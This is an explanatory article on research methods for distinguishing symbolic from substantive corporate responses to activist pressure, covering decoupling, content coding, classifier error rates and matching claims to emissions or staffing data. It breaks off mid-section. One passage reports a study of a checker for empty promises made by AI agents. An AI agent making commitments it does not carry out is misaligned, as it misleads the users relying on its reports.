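# How to tell symbolic from substantive corporate responses to pressure

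## What separates a symbolic response from a substantive one?

A pressure campaign is an organised effort by activists, employees, investors or customers to change a company's conduct without going through the law. Companies often respond with prosocial claims (public statements of commitment to socially approved aims) and with new policies, committees and job titles. Since the 1970s, sociologists of organisations have studied whether companies' conduct changes as well, and researchers in management and finance have since examined this question for executive pay, pollution and labour conditions. The same question now applies to companies that develop AI.

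Suppose campaigners publish photographs of locked fire exits in factories that sew for a clothing company. Within a month the company adopts a supplier code that forbids locked exits, appoints a head of responsible sourcing and issues a statement saying it cares about every worker who makes its clothes. These steps don't themselves unlock any exits, though they may be the start of an effort that will. The statement would read the same either way. To find out whether the response is substantive, someone has to check inspection results from before and after the announcement, how many inspectors the company employs, and whether it withdrew orders from factories that failed inspection.

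A substantive response changes the conduct under criticism, whether or not the company announces it. A symbolic response changes what the company says or formally adopts but leaves that conduct as it was. Changes to other conduct don't count as a response. If the clothing company faces a campaign about fire exits and cuts its carbon emissions in the same year, the cut may do some good, but it doesn't respond to the campaign.

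### Two kinds of gap

The idea that an organisation can adopt a policy and carry on as before comes mainly from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a theoretical article with many examples from schools and hospitals. Meyer and Rowan distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, positions and programmes, and the goals and policies that link them) from its daily work. An organisation that adopts the structures society regards as proper gains legitimacy, which brings resources and improves its odds of survival, even if the structures do nothing for the work. But general rules often fit particular work badly, and following them strictly would make the work less efficient. The organisation therefore keeps the structure on display while letting practical needs guide the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

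They also predicted how a decoupled organisation treats evidence. Close inspection would expose the gap, so the organisation makes inspection ceremonial, keeps its goals vague and obscures data on results. They gave the example of hospitals, which try to ignore information on cure rates. This is a warning for anyone testing a company's policy, because a decoupled company has the least reason to collect the figures the test needs.

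Decoupling now refers to two lasting gaps, which Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between what a company has formally adopted and what it does. For example, it has a supplier code, but nobody checks the factory exits. Means–ends decoupling is a gap between what a company does and the result it claims to seek. For example, inspectors visit every factory on schedule, but managers unlock the doors just for the visit. Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling had become the more common and more consequential kind. When nobody can see clearly whether an activity produces its intended result, they expected organisations to add internal structures, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals.

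A company can put a policy into practice and still not achieve its aim. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which built a system to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain, with local training. Many years later, the system had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms. The paper then compares four multinationals under pseudonyms: two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company. Using 81 interviews with managers and 70 documents, it identifies initiatives that the companies had clearly put into practice and examines whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought the aims had been reached. The water utility and one of the mining companies had small gaps between practice and results. Both studied what was happening at particular sites and adapted their practice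 to it. The other two companies had large gaps and had concentrated on making practice uniform.

The study covers only four companies, and its outcome measure rests on perceptions, some of them second-hand. Still, the finding is a problem for outside observers. Local experiments are harder for them to evaluate than a uniform standard, so a company with a tidy global policy can look better on paper while achieving less.

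### Incentive plans that nobody used

The best-known measurement of policy–practice decoupling concerns executive pay. During the 1980s, institutional investors such as pension funds pressed large US companies to make their managers more accountable to shareholders. Many companies responded by adopting long-term incentive plans, which pay a chief executive in shares or cash if the company meets performance goals, usually over three to six years. Adopting a plan does not change how anyone is paid until the company makes a grant under it.

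*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) applies this distinction to 408 large and medium-sized US companies, using data from 1982 to 1992. Westphal and Zajac looked for new plans in the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting. They coded an adoption as substantive if the company announced grants along with the plan, and as symbolic if it announced only the plan. Some companies might have started making grants later, so they also searched later statements, and found that every company that ever made grants had done so at adoption. Of 197 adoptions, 95 led to grants and 102 never did.

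Shareholders rewarded companies whether or not they used their plans. Westphal and Zajac measured excess returns, a share's actual return minus the return expected from the movement of shares with similar market risk. Over the two days ending on the day the proxy statement went out, companies with unused plans gained 2.13 per cent on average and companies with used plans 1.85 per cent. Over a window ending 385 days after the mailing, the figures were 1.96 and 1.59 per cent, so investors did not reverse the gains when the grants failed to appear.

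Wording also mattered. About half of the statements explained the plan as a way to align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders. Unused plans with this explanation brought a two-day gain of 2.83 per cent, against 1.37 per cent for those without it. Earlier research by the same team had found no corresponding difference between the plans themselves.

Investors may have cared whether a company used its plan, even though they reacted positively to unused ones. A careful reader of the proxy statement could have seen that it announced no grants, but Westphal and Zajac do not assume that investors at the time knew an unused plan would stay unused. Some may have expected grants the next year. It is safer to conclude only that a rising share price is not evidence of implementation. Expertise did not obviously help, since the reaction to unused plans was also positive at companies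 where institutional investors held a large part of the stock.

The study then followed two reforms that investors wanted and that are harder to fake: a board chair who is not also the chief executive, and a higher ratio of outside directors to insiders. Companies that had adopted a plan in the previous three years but not used it were less likely to separate the two posts. Their odds of doing so were less than half those of companies without a new plan (logistic regression coefficient −0.825). Used plans had a similar effect, which makes some sense because an executive with strong incentives may need less monitoring, but an unused plan provides no such incentives.

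The evidence for outside directors is weaker. The estimate for unused plans is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero and counts as significant because the test was one-tailed. Both results may also have another explanation. Westphal and Zajac had earlier found that chief executives with more influence over pay policy were more likely to leave a plan unused, and such executives would presumably also resist a separate chair. The study controls for the board's prior power, which weakens this objection but does not rule it out. If Westphal and Zajac's interpretation is right, a symbolic response not only leaves conduct unchanged but also relieves the pressure that might have produced some other change.

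### Talk and action in four combinations

Talk and action vary independently, and researchers who record only one of them will misclassify companies.

| | Conduct under criticism changes | Conduct under criticism stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Company announces a response** | Announced substantive response: new code, exits unlocked | Symbolic response: new code, exits still locked |
| **Company announces nothing** | Silent change: exits unlocked, no statement | No response |

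A study that starts from press releases misses the companies in the bottom row, including those that change without announcing it. Smith School of Business' *The Many Shades of Greenwashing* describes companies that hide their environmental work. Some of their managers think it is wrong to profit from being responsible, some are unsure of the science, and some fear investors who care mainly about financial returns. *Aligning Pay With Purpose* (2025) reports that companies that tie executive pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures overstate their performance less but may understate it more.

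Honest failure is harder to classify because it can fall in either cell of the top row. If the clothing company sincerely hires inspectors but they never reach the factories with locked exits, its conduct has not changed, so the response is symbolic by the definition above. Nestlé did change its own practices, but children kept working on the farms. Whether its response counts as substantive depends on whether critics were attacking the company's failure to monitor its suppliers or the child labour itself. Researchers have to decide this before looking at the results, or their opinion of the company will influence how they classify the response.

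### Symbolic does not mean insincere

"Symbolic" describes the relation between what a company adopts and what it does, not anyone's honesty. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the good faith surrounding a decoupled structure is "in no way fraudulent", and that people who believe in the structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. Greenwashing is a narrower and more accusing term. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) uses it for misleading consumers about a company's environmental performance or a product's environmental benefits. The charge therefore requires that somebody was misled, whereas a gap between policy and practice can exist even when nobody outside the company has read the policy.

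A company can also fail to practice its policy without intending to. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) is based on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinationals. Companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, some of the decoupling was intentional and some emerged unplanned. Smith School of Business gives the example of a clothing company that does not deal directly with the mills that weave its fabric. It can make false claims about its products because it does not know its own supply chain.

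Intent is also much harder to establish than conduct. A company consists of many people, who may back the same policy for different reasons. *Corporate Purpose*, a theoretical paper on companies' declared aims, argues that the reasons they give in public are justifications their audience will accept and don't reveal what they think. Interviews on the scale of Crilly and colleagues' study are expensive and depend on the company's cooperation, whereas an outsider can check whether a door is locked or a grant is missing. Intent still matters to campaigners, who may want to help a company that tried and failed and press harder on one that never tried. But a researcher can show that conduct did not change without establishing the motive.

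### Is a new committee an action or a claim?

Some responses fall between a bare statement and a changed practice, and how to classify them is disputed. Examples are a new committee, a new officer, a sustainability report, or an environmental target in the chief executive's bonus. Some studies count these as substantive. There is a case for doing so, because the company has changed its organisation and perhaps spent money, and evidence suggests that committees and reports can change later behaviour.

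Westphal says that researchers have missed token change because they took the mere presence of social criteria in executives' appraisals as proof that no decoupling had occurred (*The Systemic Symbolic Management of Corporate Purpose and Social Responsibility*, a recorded talk on his 2023 paper, *Systemic Symbolic Management, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Corporate Purpose*). His main example is the board's sustainability committee. According to surveys and interviews by him and his co-authors, directors do not normally expect the full board to consider the committee's business when it makes strategic decisions. If other directors discuss social or environmental effects at all, they tend to do so after the decision, while preparing to explain it to outsiders. Managers then cite the committee as evidence of their commitment.

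He makes the same argument about pay, saying that social performance has only a token place in American executives' incentive plans except in rare cases. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) give the example of Xcel Energy, which based 75 per cent of its incentives on growth in earnings per share and 25 per cent on other criteria, including environmental footprint. A study that records only whether a company has such criteria would put Xcel in the same category as a company that bases one per cent of its incentives on them. Westphal and Zajac's coding had the same weakness, because grants in their sample ranged from 2 to 93 per cent of total pay and they counted even a 2 per cent grant as "substantive" adoption.

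Westphal's talk gives no figures for the surveys, so it doesn't establish how common token committees are. Other research supports the talk's point about pay. *ESG Metrics in CEO Pay*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), finds little evidence that such metrics lead to better outcomes or meaningful changes in how companies are run, although they seem to reduce dissent among shareholders. *Aligning Pay With Purpose* finds that ESG-linked pay curbs overstatement, but this doesn't necessarily show that performance improves, because a company can close the gap between its reports and its performance by claiming less. Job titles are no more reliable, since the same title can come with or without a role in strategy. According to an article carried by the American Association for Physician Leadership, chief sustainability officers long worked as a kind of covert public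 relations staff with virtually no part in strategy, but some now help to shape it.

It is sensible to code a new structure, such as a committee or a bonus tied to a target, as a claim and then look for evidence that the company uses it. For a committee, the evidence includes whether it saw the proposal before the board decided and whether it has ever stopped or altered one. For a bonus, it includes what share depends on the target and whether anyone has lost money by missing it.

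### What every design needs

A study that can answer such questions needs a coded claim, an operational record and a matching rule. The coded claim is a statement or policy classified by rules explicit enough that a second reader would classify it the same way. The operational record is data on what the company did, such as emissions, spending, staffing or inspection results, rather than on what it said it aimed to do. The matching rule, fixed in advance, specifies which record would confirm or contradict which claim, and over what period. Westphal and Zajac had all three in unusually convenient form. Their claim was a new plan in a proxy statement, their record was the grants reported in the same series of documents, and their rule was to count a plan without any announced grant as symbolic.

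The clothing company's response is harder to test. The coded claim is the ban on locked exits in supplier factories. The record is a set of inspection results, preferably from unannounced visits, covering the year before the campaign and the two years after it. The rule might be that the claim fails if inspectors still find locked exits in more than one factory in twenty during the second year after the campaign. The test excludes the company's sentence about caring for every worker because no inspection result could contradict it.

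## How do researchers turn public statements into data?

Researchers code claims using a method called content analysis. To study the clothing company, they would collect its statements from before and after the campaign, divide them into units of the same kind, decide what each unit claims, and count the claims. Every step involves a choice that can change the count.

### Counting press releases after a boycott

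McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, asked whether companies make more prosocial claims after activists announce a boycott. Research assistants searched six national US newspapers for the word "boycott" and found 195 boycotts of publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005, some with more than one target. Dropping companies with incomplete financial data and companies that changed hands in the year of the boycott left 221 boycott-company pairs. The sample is missing boycotts that none of these newspapers covered, and their targets probably had less reason to respond.

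McDonnell and King chose press releases as their documents. A company can issue one within hours, choose when to do so, and reach the same news outlets that activists rely on. Annual reports come out too rarely to show what changed in the months after a boycott. However, a company that answered its critics only on its website would look silent in press-release data. The researchers searched the two largest press-release services in the Factiva database for each company's releases about social action, from six months before the boycott was announced to six months after.

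They coded each release as a single unit, so a short notice counted as much as a long one. Other researchers code paragraphs or sentences, which gives more weight to companies that write at length.

A codebook sets out what belongs in each category and how to settle borderline cases. McDonnell and King included press releases in which a company associated itself with activities such as disaster relief, environmental protection, diversity initiatives, education or the arts. They excluded releases the company had not sent itself, and announcements of awards, because someone else decides when a company wins one. A magazine's praise for an employer a month after a boycott begins, for example, isn't evidence of how the employer responded.

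The search produced 1,283 prosocial claims. Boycotted companies made 2.42 on average in the six months before the announcement and 3.37 in the six months after. Their other press releases did not increase, so they were not just publishing more of everything.

All large companies might have been making more such claims at the time, so McDonnell and King also needed a comparison group. For each boycotted company, they randomly drew three others from the 500 largest public companies, all with a similar standing in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies. They coded the releases of all three and kept the company whose earlier number of claims was closest to the boycotted company's. The matched companies started at 2.61 claims and fell to about 2.41 (calculated from the whole-sample averages). The change in boycotted companies minus the change in matched ones (a difference-in-differences)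 is therefore about 1.15 claims per company. A regression that adjusts for the number of other releases gives a coefficient of 0.455, which means the boycotted companies' rate of claims was about 58 per cent higher than if they had followed the same path as the matched companies.

Companies varied widely around the average: one made 12 fewer claims after the boycott and another made 17 more. Companies that had made many prosocial claims beforehand tended to make many afterwards, and heavy news coverage made little difference to those that had made none. McDonnell and King found no significant change in the length of the claims, how often they announced a donation, the sums donated or how often the company worked with a partner.

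None of the releases issued after a boycott mentioned it. McDonnell and King interpret this as an attempt to dilute bad publicity without acknowledging the critics. As a result, their count also mixes claims about the disputed conduct, if there were any, with claims about everything else. To find out whether the clothing company responded to criticism of its fire exits, a researcher would need a separate code for claims about factory safety.

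The study is good evidence that companies talk more about their good works after a boycott. It did not measure whether they changed the conduct that activists objected to, so a company that gave in and a company that ignored every demand could have the same count. It also doesn't show that companies only talk, since many of the claims may describe real donations and programmes.

### Would a second coder get the same count?

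Coders can disagree about whether a release is prosocial. A bank that announces loans for small businesses might be helping its community or selling a product. Researchers therefore have two people code the same sample independently, then measure their agreement before resolving differences.

The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure because coders agree on some units by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

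kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 200 releases. Both code 60 as prosocial and 110 as not prosocial, and each codes a further 15 as prosocial that the other does not. Observed agreement is 170 out of 200, or 0.85. Each coder labels 75 releases prosocial, or 37.5 per cent. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, both would choose prosocial with probability 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.14 and both would choose not prosocial with probability 0.625 × 0.625 = 0.39. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.53. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.68.

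The correction matters most when a category is rare. If the two coders each label 10 of the 200 releases prosocial but never pick the same one, they still agree on 180 releases, or 90 per cent. Kappa is slightly below zero, which correctly reflects that they have no shared idea of what counts as prosocial.

Kappa can also obscure large differences between coders' counts. If all 30 disagreements in the first example went the same way, the first coder would say yes to 90 releases and the second to 60. Kappa would hardly change, at 0.69, but the first coder's count would be 50% higher than the second's. A study that reports counts should give each coder's total as well as kappa.

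Researchers judge kappa values by convention. For *ESG-Bench* (2026), a dataset about ESG reports, pairs of annotators with doctoral-level training checked answers that a language model had drawn from the reports. Kappa was 69, 73 and 87 per cent in three groups, and the paper calls the lower two "substantial" agreement and the highest near-perfect.

McDonnell and King give no figure for agreement between coders, so a reader can't tell how much their count depends on who did the coding. Random mistakes would not produce an increase in the count for boycotted companies alone. But a coder who expected boycotted companies to boast might have counted doubtful statements as boasts. Hiding company names and dates from the coders removes most of this risk.

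### How strong is the claim?

A simple count gives the clothing company the same credit for "we care about every worker" as for a promise to unlock particular doors by a particular day. Coding a claim's strength separates them. Five features do most of the work:

| Feature | Question for the coder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific action | What will the company do? | Unlock and inspect every fire exit |
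| Quantity | How much, or how many? | In all 240 supplier factories |
| Deadline | By when? | By 30 June next year |
| Named owner | Who answers for it? | The head of responsible sourcing |
| Means of checking | How could an outsider find out? | Outside inspectors publish results for each factory |

The sentence about caring for workers has none of the five features. Recording each feature separately is more useful than publishing only a total, because the features serve different purposes. A promise with a quantity but no deadline can never fail, because the company can always say it is still working on it. A named owner makes follow-up easier but doesn't make the promise more testable. A percentage also needs a baseline year, because "30 per cent fewer violations" means little without one.

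Coders also need a rule for hedges. "We will unlock exits where possible" mentions an action but lets the company decide how much of it to carry out. A strict codebook would give such a sentence no credit for quantity. The same five questions apply to an AI developer's safety commitment, although published scorecards use their own rubrics.

Some researchers code the type of response directly. Fairchild, Hawn and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Inequality, Social Movement, and Company Actions*, had several raters sort 632 actions on gender by 424 companies between 2015 and mid-2020. They treated public statements, reports, advertising campaigns and awards as symbolic. They treated large revisions of harassment policies or pay practices, and new senior posts for gender issues, as substantive. Investors and the public reacted negatively to symbolic actions that companies took under pressure, and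 showed no clear reaction to any other type.

That seems to conflict with Westphal and Zajac's finding that share prices rose when companies adopted incentive plans they never used, but the researchers defined "symbolic" differently. Westphal and Zajac checked whether a company made any grants under its plan, whereas Fairchild and colleagues classified the kind of action. An advertising campaign looks symbolic on the day it starts, unlike an incentive plan or a new senior post that turns out to have no influence.

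### The cheap-talk index

Reading by hand limits a study to a few thousand documents. Climate Policy Initiative turned to machine learning in 2024, when it expanded its tracking of development banks' climate commitments from 70 institutions to 170 and its old system could no longer handle the volume of text.

The best-known automated measure of vague corporate promises comes from Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*. It uses ClimateBERT, a small language model. The researchers started with a model trained on ordinary text and trained it further on about two million paragraphs from climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. They then trained it on paragraphs that people had labelled to produce classifiers, programs that assign each paragraph to a category.

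One classifier picks out paragraphs about climate. Another marks those that contain a commitment or an action, and a third divides paragraphs into specific and non-specific. A specific paragraph gives clear, tangible details that are particular to the company. The cheap-talk index is a ratio:

cheap-talk index = non-specific commitment paragraphs / all commitment paragraphs

If 26 of the 40 commitment paragraphs in a company's annual report are non-specific, its index is 0.65. A report with no commitments has no index, so the measure leaves out silent companies. A report whose only commitment is vague scores 1, the same as a report with fifty commitments that are all vague. Commitments also include actions the company has already taken, so a vague account of last year's work raises the index just as a vague promise does. A company can lower its score without changing its conduct by adding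 specific paragraphs about minor projects.

Bingler and colleagues applied the classifiers to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World, an index of large companies in rich countries. Climate Action 100+, a group of investors, presses selected companies on climate policy. Those companies scored about 0.04 to 0.06 lower on the researchers' index than others in the same sector and year. Companies that publicly supported a set of voluntary recommendations on climate disclosure scored somewhat higher. Investor pressure may have improved the companies' conduct or only the wording of their reports, and the researchers' index can't distinguish the two.

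The index's relation to emissions is weaker than the study's conclusion that "cheap talkers increase emissions more" suggests. Over 2010 to 2020 as a whole, the index had no significant relation to the change in a company's emissions. In 2017 to 2020, however, a higher index went with faster growth in total emissions, which include emissions from suppliers and from customers' use of products (coefficient about 0.32, p < 0.001). For emissions from the company's own operations and the energy it buys, the relation was significant in only one of two regressions.

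These regressions compare companies within a sector and year, adjusting for country, rather than comparing each company with itself over time. Fast-growing companies may both write vaguer reports and emit more each year, in which case the vagueness wouldn't be evidence about their climate efforts.

Controlling for lasting differences between companies can greatly weaken a result. In a later study, *Measuring climate credibility?*, Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026) divided companies' emissions growth by the amount of climate language in the previous year's earnings calls, and tested whether this ratio was related to how much of a company's debt came from banks. When they compared companies within industries, a higher ratio went with a smaller share of bank debt (coefficient −0.096, p = 0.016). When they removed lasting differences between companies, using the same observations, the coefficient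 shrank to −0.018 and was no longer significant. Their outcome was debt, so this doesn't refute the earlier emissions result, but that result needs the same test.

### How often do classifiers make mistakes?

Researchers usually judge a classifier by its precision, the share of flagged units that belong to the category, and its recall, the share of units in the category that it finds. The F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

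In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025) tested six models on 29 sets of labelled climate text, including the ClimateBERT sets for commitments and specificity. DistilRoBERTa, the type of model on which ClimateBERT is built, reached an average F1 of 0.75 after training on the labelled examples. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model from OpenAI, scored 0.70 without such training. A much older method that only weighs how often each word occurs scored 0.69. These averages cover many tasks, so they don't give the error rate of the cheap-talk index, but they suggest that much of the models' apparent skill comes from vocabulary. A classifier that has learned to associate numbers and dates with specificity will readily label text that contains them as specific.

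GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may do better, but some of its apparent errors come from the human labels. Calamai and colleagues examined 503 of these apparent errors and found that the label was plainly wrong in 17 per cent, while more than one label could fit in another 39 per cent. Fewer than half were clear mistakes by the model. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) similarly reports that, for sentences on ESG topics, models had the most trouble with governance, where human annotators also agreed least.

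Language models can make weak claims look stronger than they are by misreading a company's statements. *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks* (2025) gives examples in which models missed the hedge in "where possible" or the fact that a company had reduced its safety measures.

Researchers have also begun to automate checks on whether promises were kept. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests a checker for promises made by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users. Two people labelling the outcomes independently reached a kappa of 0.94, while the checker's agreement with the human labels was 0.70. The checker found 92 per cent of the failures that people identified, but only 69 per cent of the failures it flagged were real. It often mistook a postponement or a clarifying question for an empty promise. Corporate promises are probably harder to check, because their outcomes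 may take years to appear and lie outside the text.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can distort a comparison over time. For example, a classifier might catch 90 per cent of vague paragraphs and wrongly flag 10 per cent of specific ones. If half of a company's paragraphs are vague, the errors cancel out and the classifier flags 50 per cent. If the vague share then falls to 10 per cent, the classifier flags 18 per cent, so it measures a fall of 32 percentage points instead of 40. Researchers can correct for this if they hand-code a random sample from each period and publish the error rates.

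The sample should also consist of the same units as the main study. According to ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-commitment*, the commitment classifier was trained on paragraphs and may not perform well on sentences. Researchers would need to test it again before using it on press releases or social media posts. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) applies the same classifiers to paragraphs and then uses thresholds to label whole reports, so the choice of thresholds can also change a company's category.

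### Vague wording is a warning sign

A company that intends to act has some reason to be specific, since details help its staff carry out the plan and help others believe in it, while a company with no such intention has good reason to leave them out. Vagueness is therefore worth investigating, especially when the company is specific about other matters in the same document. But a company may also be vague because it has only begun to study the problem, or because its lawyers fear a lawsuit over a missed target. Specific promises can fail too, and a deadline twenty years away is easy to announce.

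Counting words on a topic is even less informative than coding statements for vagueness. Chortareas and colleagues point out that climate language in an earnings call may concern a commitment, a risk to the business or a question from an analyst, and that their word count doesn't identify promises. They add that emissions can rise because a company is growing, or fall because it sold a factory that still pollutes under its new owner. They therefore don't call a company a greenwasher when it talks a lot about climate and its emissions rise.

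Researchers can establish from text alone what a company promised, when it made the promise, and whether it later weakened it. If the clothing company replaces "all 240 factories by 30 June" with "as soon as practicable", the two versions of its website prove the change. But researchers need inspection results to tell whether the exits are locked, and records of emissions or capital spending to tell whether a company kept a climate promise.

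## How are claims matched with emissions, spending and staffing records?

Once researchers have coded what a company claims, they need a record that could prove the claim wrong. The matching rule determines which record they use, and that choice can reverse their conclusion. Suppose an electric utility upgrades one power station and burns more coal at three others. Records for the upgraded station would show that emissions fell, while records for the whole company would show that they rose.

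### Reported cuts, rising emissions

From the mid-1990s, US companies could report cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary registry run by the Department of Energy. The Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) explain that the department kept the original rules flexible to attract as many participants as possible. A company could report its total emissions, its reductions, or a single activity that reduced part of its emissions. It could also choose as its baseline any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical level, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a press release about an early version of the study described below.

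Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. Utilities also had to file detailed data on fuel use with a federal regulator, and the carbon dioxide from burning a given fuel is fairly predictable. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

discrepancy = reported reduction − (baseline emissions − current emissions)

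Suppose a utility emitted 10 million tons in its baseline year and emits 10.6 million now, but reports a saving of 0.2 million tons from a new boiler. Its actual reduction is −0.6 million tons, so the discrepancy is 0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.8 million tons, even if the boiler figure is accurate.

The early version covered 550 reports over eight years. In 323 of them, or 59 per cent, the company's emissions had risen. The published study found that participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas non-participants' emissions fell. The campaign group NRDC described the same pattern across the industry. By 1999, a hundred power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects, while the industry's carbon dioxide emissions had risen by about 20 per cent since 1990.

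Lyon blamed loose reporting rules rather than accusing the companies of lying. The comparison's main weakness is that total emissions reflect growth as well as effort. Participants tended to be large utilities with growing demand, so they could have made real savings and still emitted more. Total emissions are the right test for "we are reducing our emissions" but too strict for "this project saved 200,000 tons". Kim and Lyon also found that participation had no significant effect on the change in carbon intensity. Large savings should have affected that measure even at a growing company, so growth alone probably doesn't explain the discrepancy.

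The study is less clear about the role of activists. The press release said participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups, but the published version found that pressure from these groups made participation less likely. It suggested that the groups saw the registry as greenwash.

The department tightened the rules in 2006 and required participants to report reductions for the whole company. In 2025 it proposed to rescind the rules on certification and independent verification. *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025), written for a free-market advocacy group, supports the proposal. Anyone who compares registry reports over time therefore has to check which rules applied in each year.

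### Disclosing the less harmful figures

A company can mislead with accurate figures if it publishes the minor ones and withholds the rest. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), measured this with two ratios:

absolute disclosure ratio = indicators disclosed / all relevant indicators

weighted disclosure ratio = damage from disclosed indicators / damage from all relevant indicators

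selective disclosure = absolute disclosure ratio − weighted disclosure ratio

Suppose ten environmental indicators are relevant to a company. It discloses six, which account for 20 per cent of its environmental damage. Its score is 0.60 − 0.20, or 0.40. If it had disclosed only the other four, its score would be 0.40 − 0.80, or −0.40. A high positive score means the company looks more open than it is.

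The data came from Trucost, a company that sells environmental data. Trucost tracks more than 700 indicators and selects those relevant to each company's industries. It counts an indicator as disclosed only if the company publishes a number for its worldwide operations. To estimate damage, it multiplies the typical pollution and resource use per dollar of revenue in each industry by the company's revenue from that industry, then puts a dollar value on the result. For example, it valued the damage from a ton of greenhouse gas at $31.

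The study covers 4,750 companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. In a 2014 working version by Marquis and Toffel, the average score was −0.10, so the typical company disclosed a larger share of its damage than of its indicators. Companies that did more damage were less selective. A company one standard deviation worse on environmental performance scored about 0.10 lower, nearly half a standard deviation of the score. The link was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person, although the number of groups had no clear relation to the score overall. Marquis and colleagues concluded that damaging companies attract more scrutiny and so risk more if they are caught hiding something.

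A company scores 0 whether it discloses nothing or everything. This could have distorted the result, because a company that disclosed nothing would look more selective than average. Marquis and Toffel repeated the analysis without those companies and got nearly the same results.

The damage estimates are a bigger problem, because two steelmakers with the same revenue get the same estimated emissions even if one has fitted better filters. The weighted ratio therefore shows whether a company discloses the kinds of pollution that usually matter in its industries, but not how much it pollutes. The score is a reasonable test of the company's response if campaigners want it to publish its figures, but not if they want it to pollute less, since the score can improve without any cut in pollution.

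### Words, strategies and money at four oil companies

Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, asked whether the four companies moved from fossil fuels towards clean energy between 2009 and 2020. They compared three kinds of data:

- **Words.** They counted 39 keywords in annual reports and divided by the length of each report.
- **Strategies.** They scored 25 indicators each year, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for actions. An indicator scored +1 if the company's documents supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 if there was no evidence either way.
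- **Money and output.** They collected figures on capital spending, earnings, production, reserves, sales and investment in clean energy.

They did not combine these into a single number. The comparison shows whether the three moved together.

The companies' language changed more than their pledges or actions. Mentions of climate-change keywords in BP's annual reports rose from 22 in 2009 to 326 in 2020, and Shell's mentions of "renewable" rose from 3 to 91. Pledges also increased, especially at BP and Shell after 2016, but actions lagged behind. Chevron and ExxonMobil never scored above zero for actions. Li and colleagues concluded that the companies still depended on fossil fuels and that their spending on clean energy was insignificant and opaque.

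Individual pledges provide some of the most useful evidence. In its 2019 annual report, BP pledged to shift investment away from oil and gas, but it added 58,000 square kilometres of exploration acreage that same year. Shell promised to invest $1–2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but published a figure only for 2020, which was $0.9 billion.

None of the companies published its annual clean-energy spending in a consistent form, and ExxonMobil and Chevron published no amounts. The researchers had to use outside estimates that gave only a cumulative total for 2010 to late 2018, which can't show whether spending rose after a pledge. A missing figure doesn't prove that a company spent nothing, so it is better to code the claim as unverifiable than as false, and to report how many claims are unverifiable.

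The study's main weakness is its definition of an action. A company can meet five of the 11 action indicators by drawing up a strategy or plan, another by joining an industry climate initiative, and another by disclosing its clean-energy spending. Only three directly concern production, exploration or the share of capital spent on clean energy. If a new plan counts as a claim until there is evidence that the company uses it, several of these "actions" are claims. Counting them as actions makes the companies look more active than they were, so reclassifying them would strengthen the study's conclusion.

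The scoring can also overstate the gap between pledges and actions, because the maximum is 14 points for pledges and 11 for actions. A company that made every pledge and took every action would still seem to promise more than it did. Comparing each score as a percentage of its maximum would fix this. The type of report can also skew keyword counts. ExxonMobil published only short summary reports in every year but 2020, which probably inflated its keyword rate, and the rate fell sharply when a full report became available.

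### Talk about diversity and the people employed

Staffing records can test claims about hiring and promotion. In *Diversity Washing*, Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024) compared how much listed US companies discussed diversity in voluntary disclosures with the gender and racial make-up of their workforces. They classified companies that discussed diversity excessively relative to the diversity of their employees as "diversity washers". These companies received better ESG ratings and more investment from ESG-focused funds. They were also more likely to commit discrimination violations and to get negative news coverage of their treatment of staff.

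A measure like this can misjudge a company that has just started to change, because the make-up of a workforce changes slowly. Suppose women hold 20 per cent of a company's jobs, and the company doubles their share of new hires from 20 to 40 per cent. If a tenth of the staff leave and are replaced each year, and those who leave are typical of the workforce, the share of women is 22 per cent after one year and 23.8 per cent after two. A comparison of the company's statements with its total workforce would show little progress despite the change in hiring.

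The discrimination violations make it harder to believe that most diversity washers were sincere companies at an early stage. To judge an individual company, however, a researcher should look at hiring, promotion and departures as well as the total. The comparison should also account for where the company recruits and for which jobs, since engineering firms and hospitals draw different applicants.

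### How a gap score can mislead

Many studies reduce the comparison to a single number, often called a gap score or decoupling score. One common version first standardises claims and conduct, so that researchers can subtract one from the other even though they have different units:

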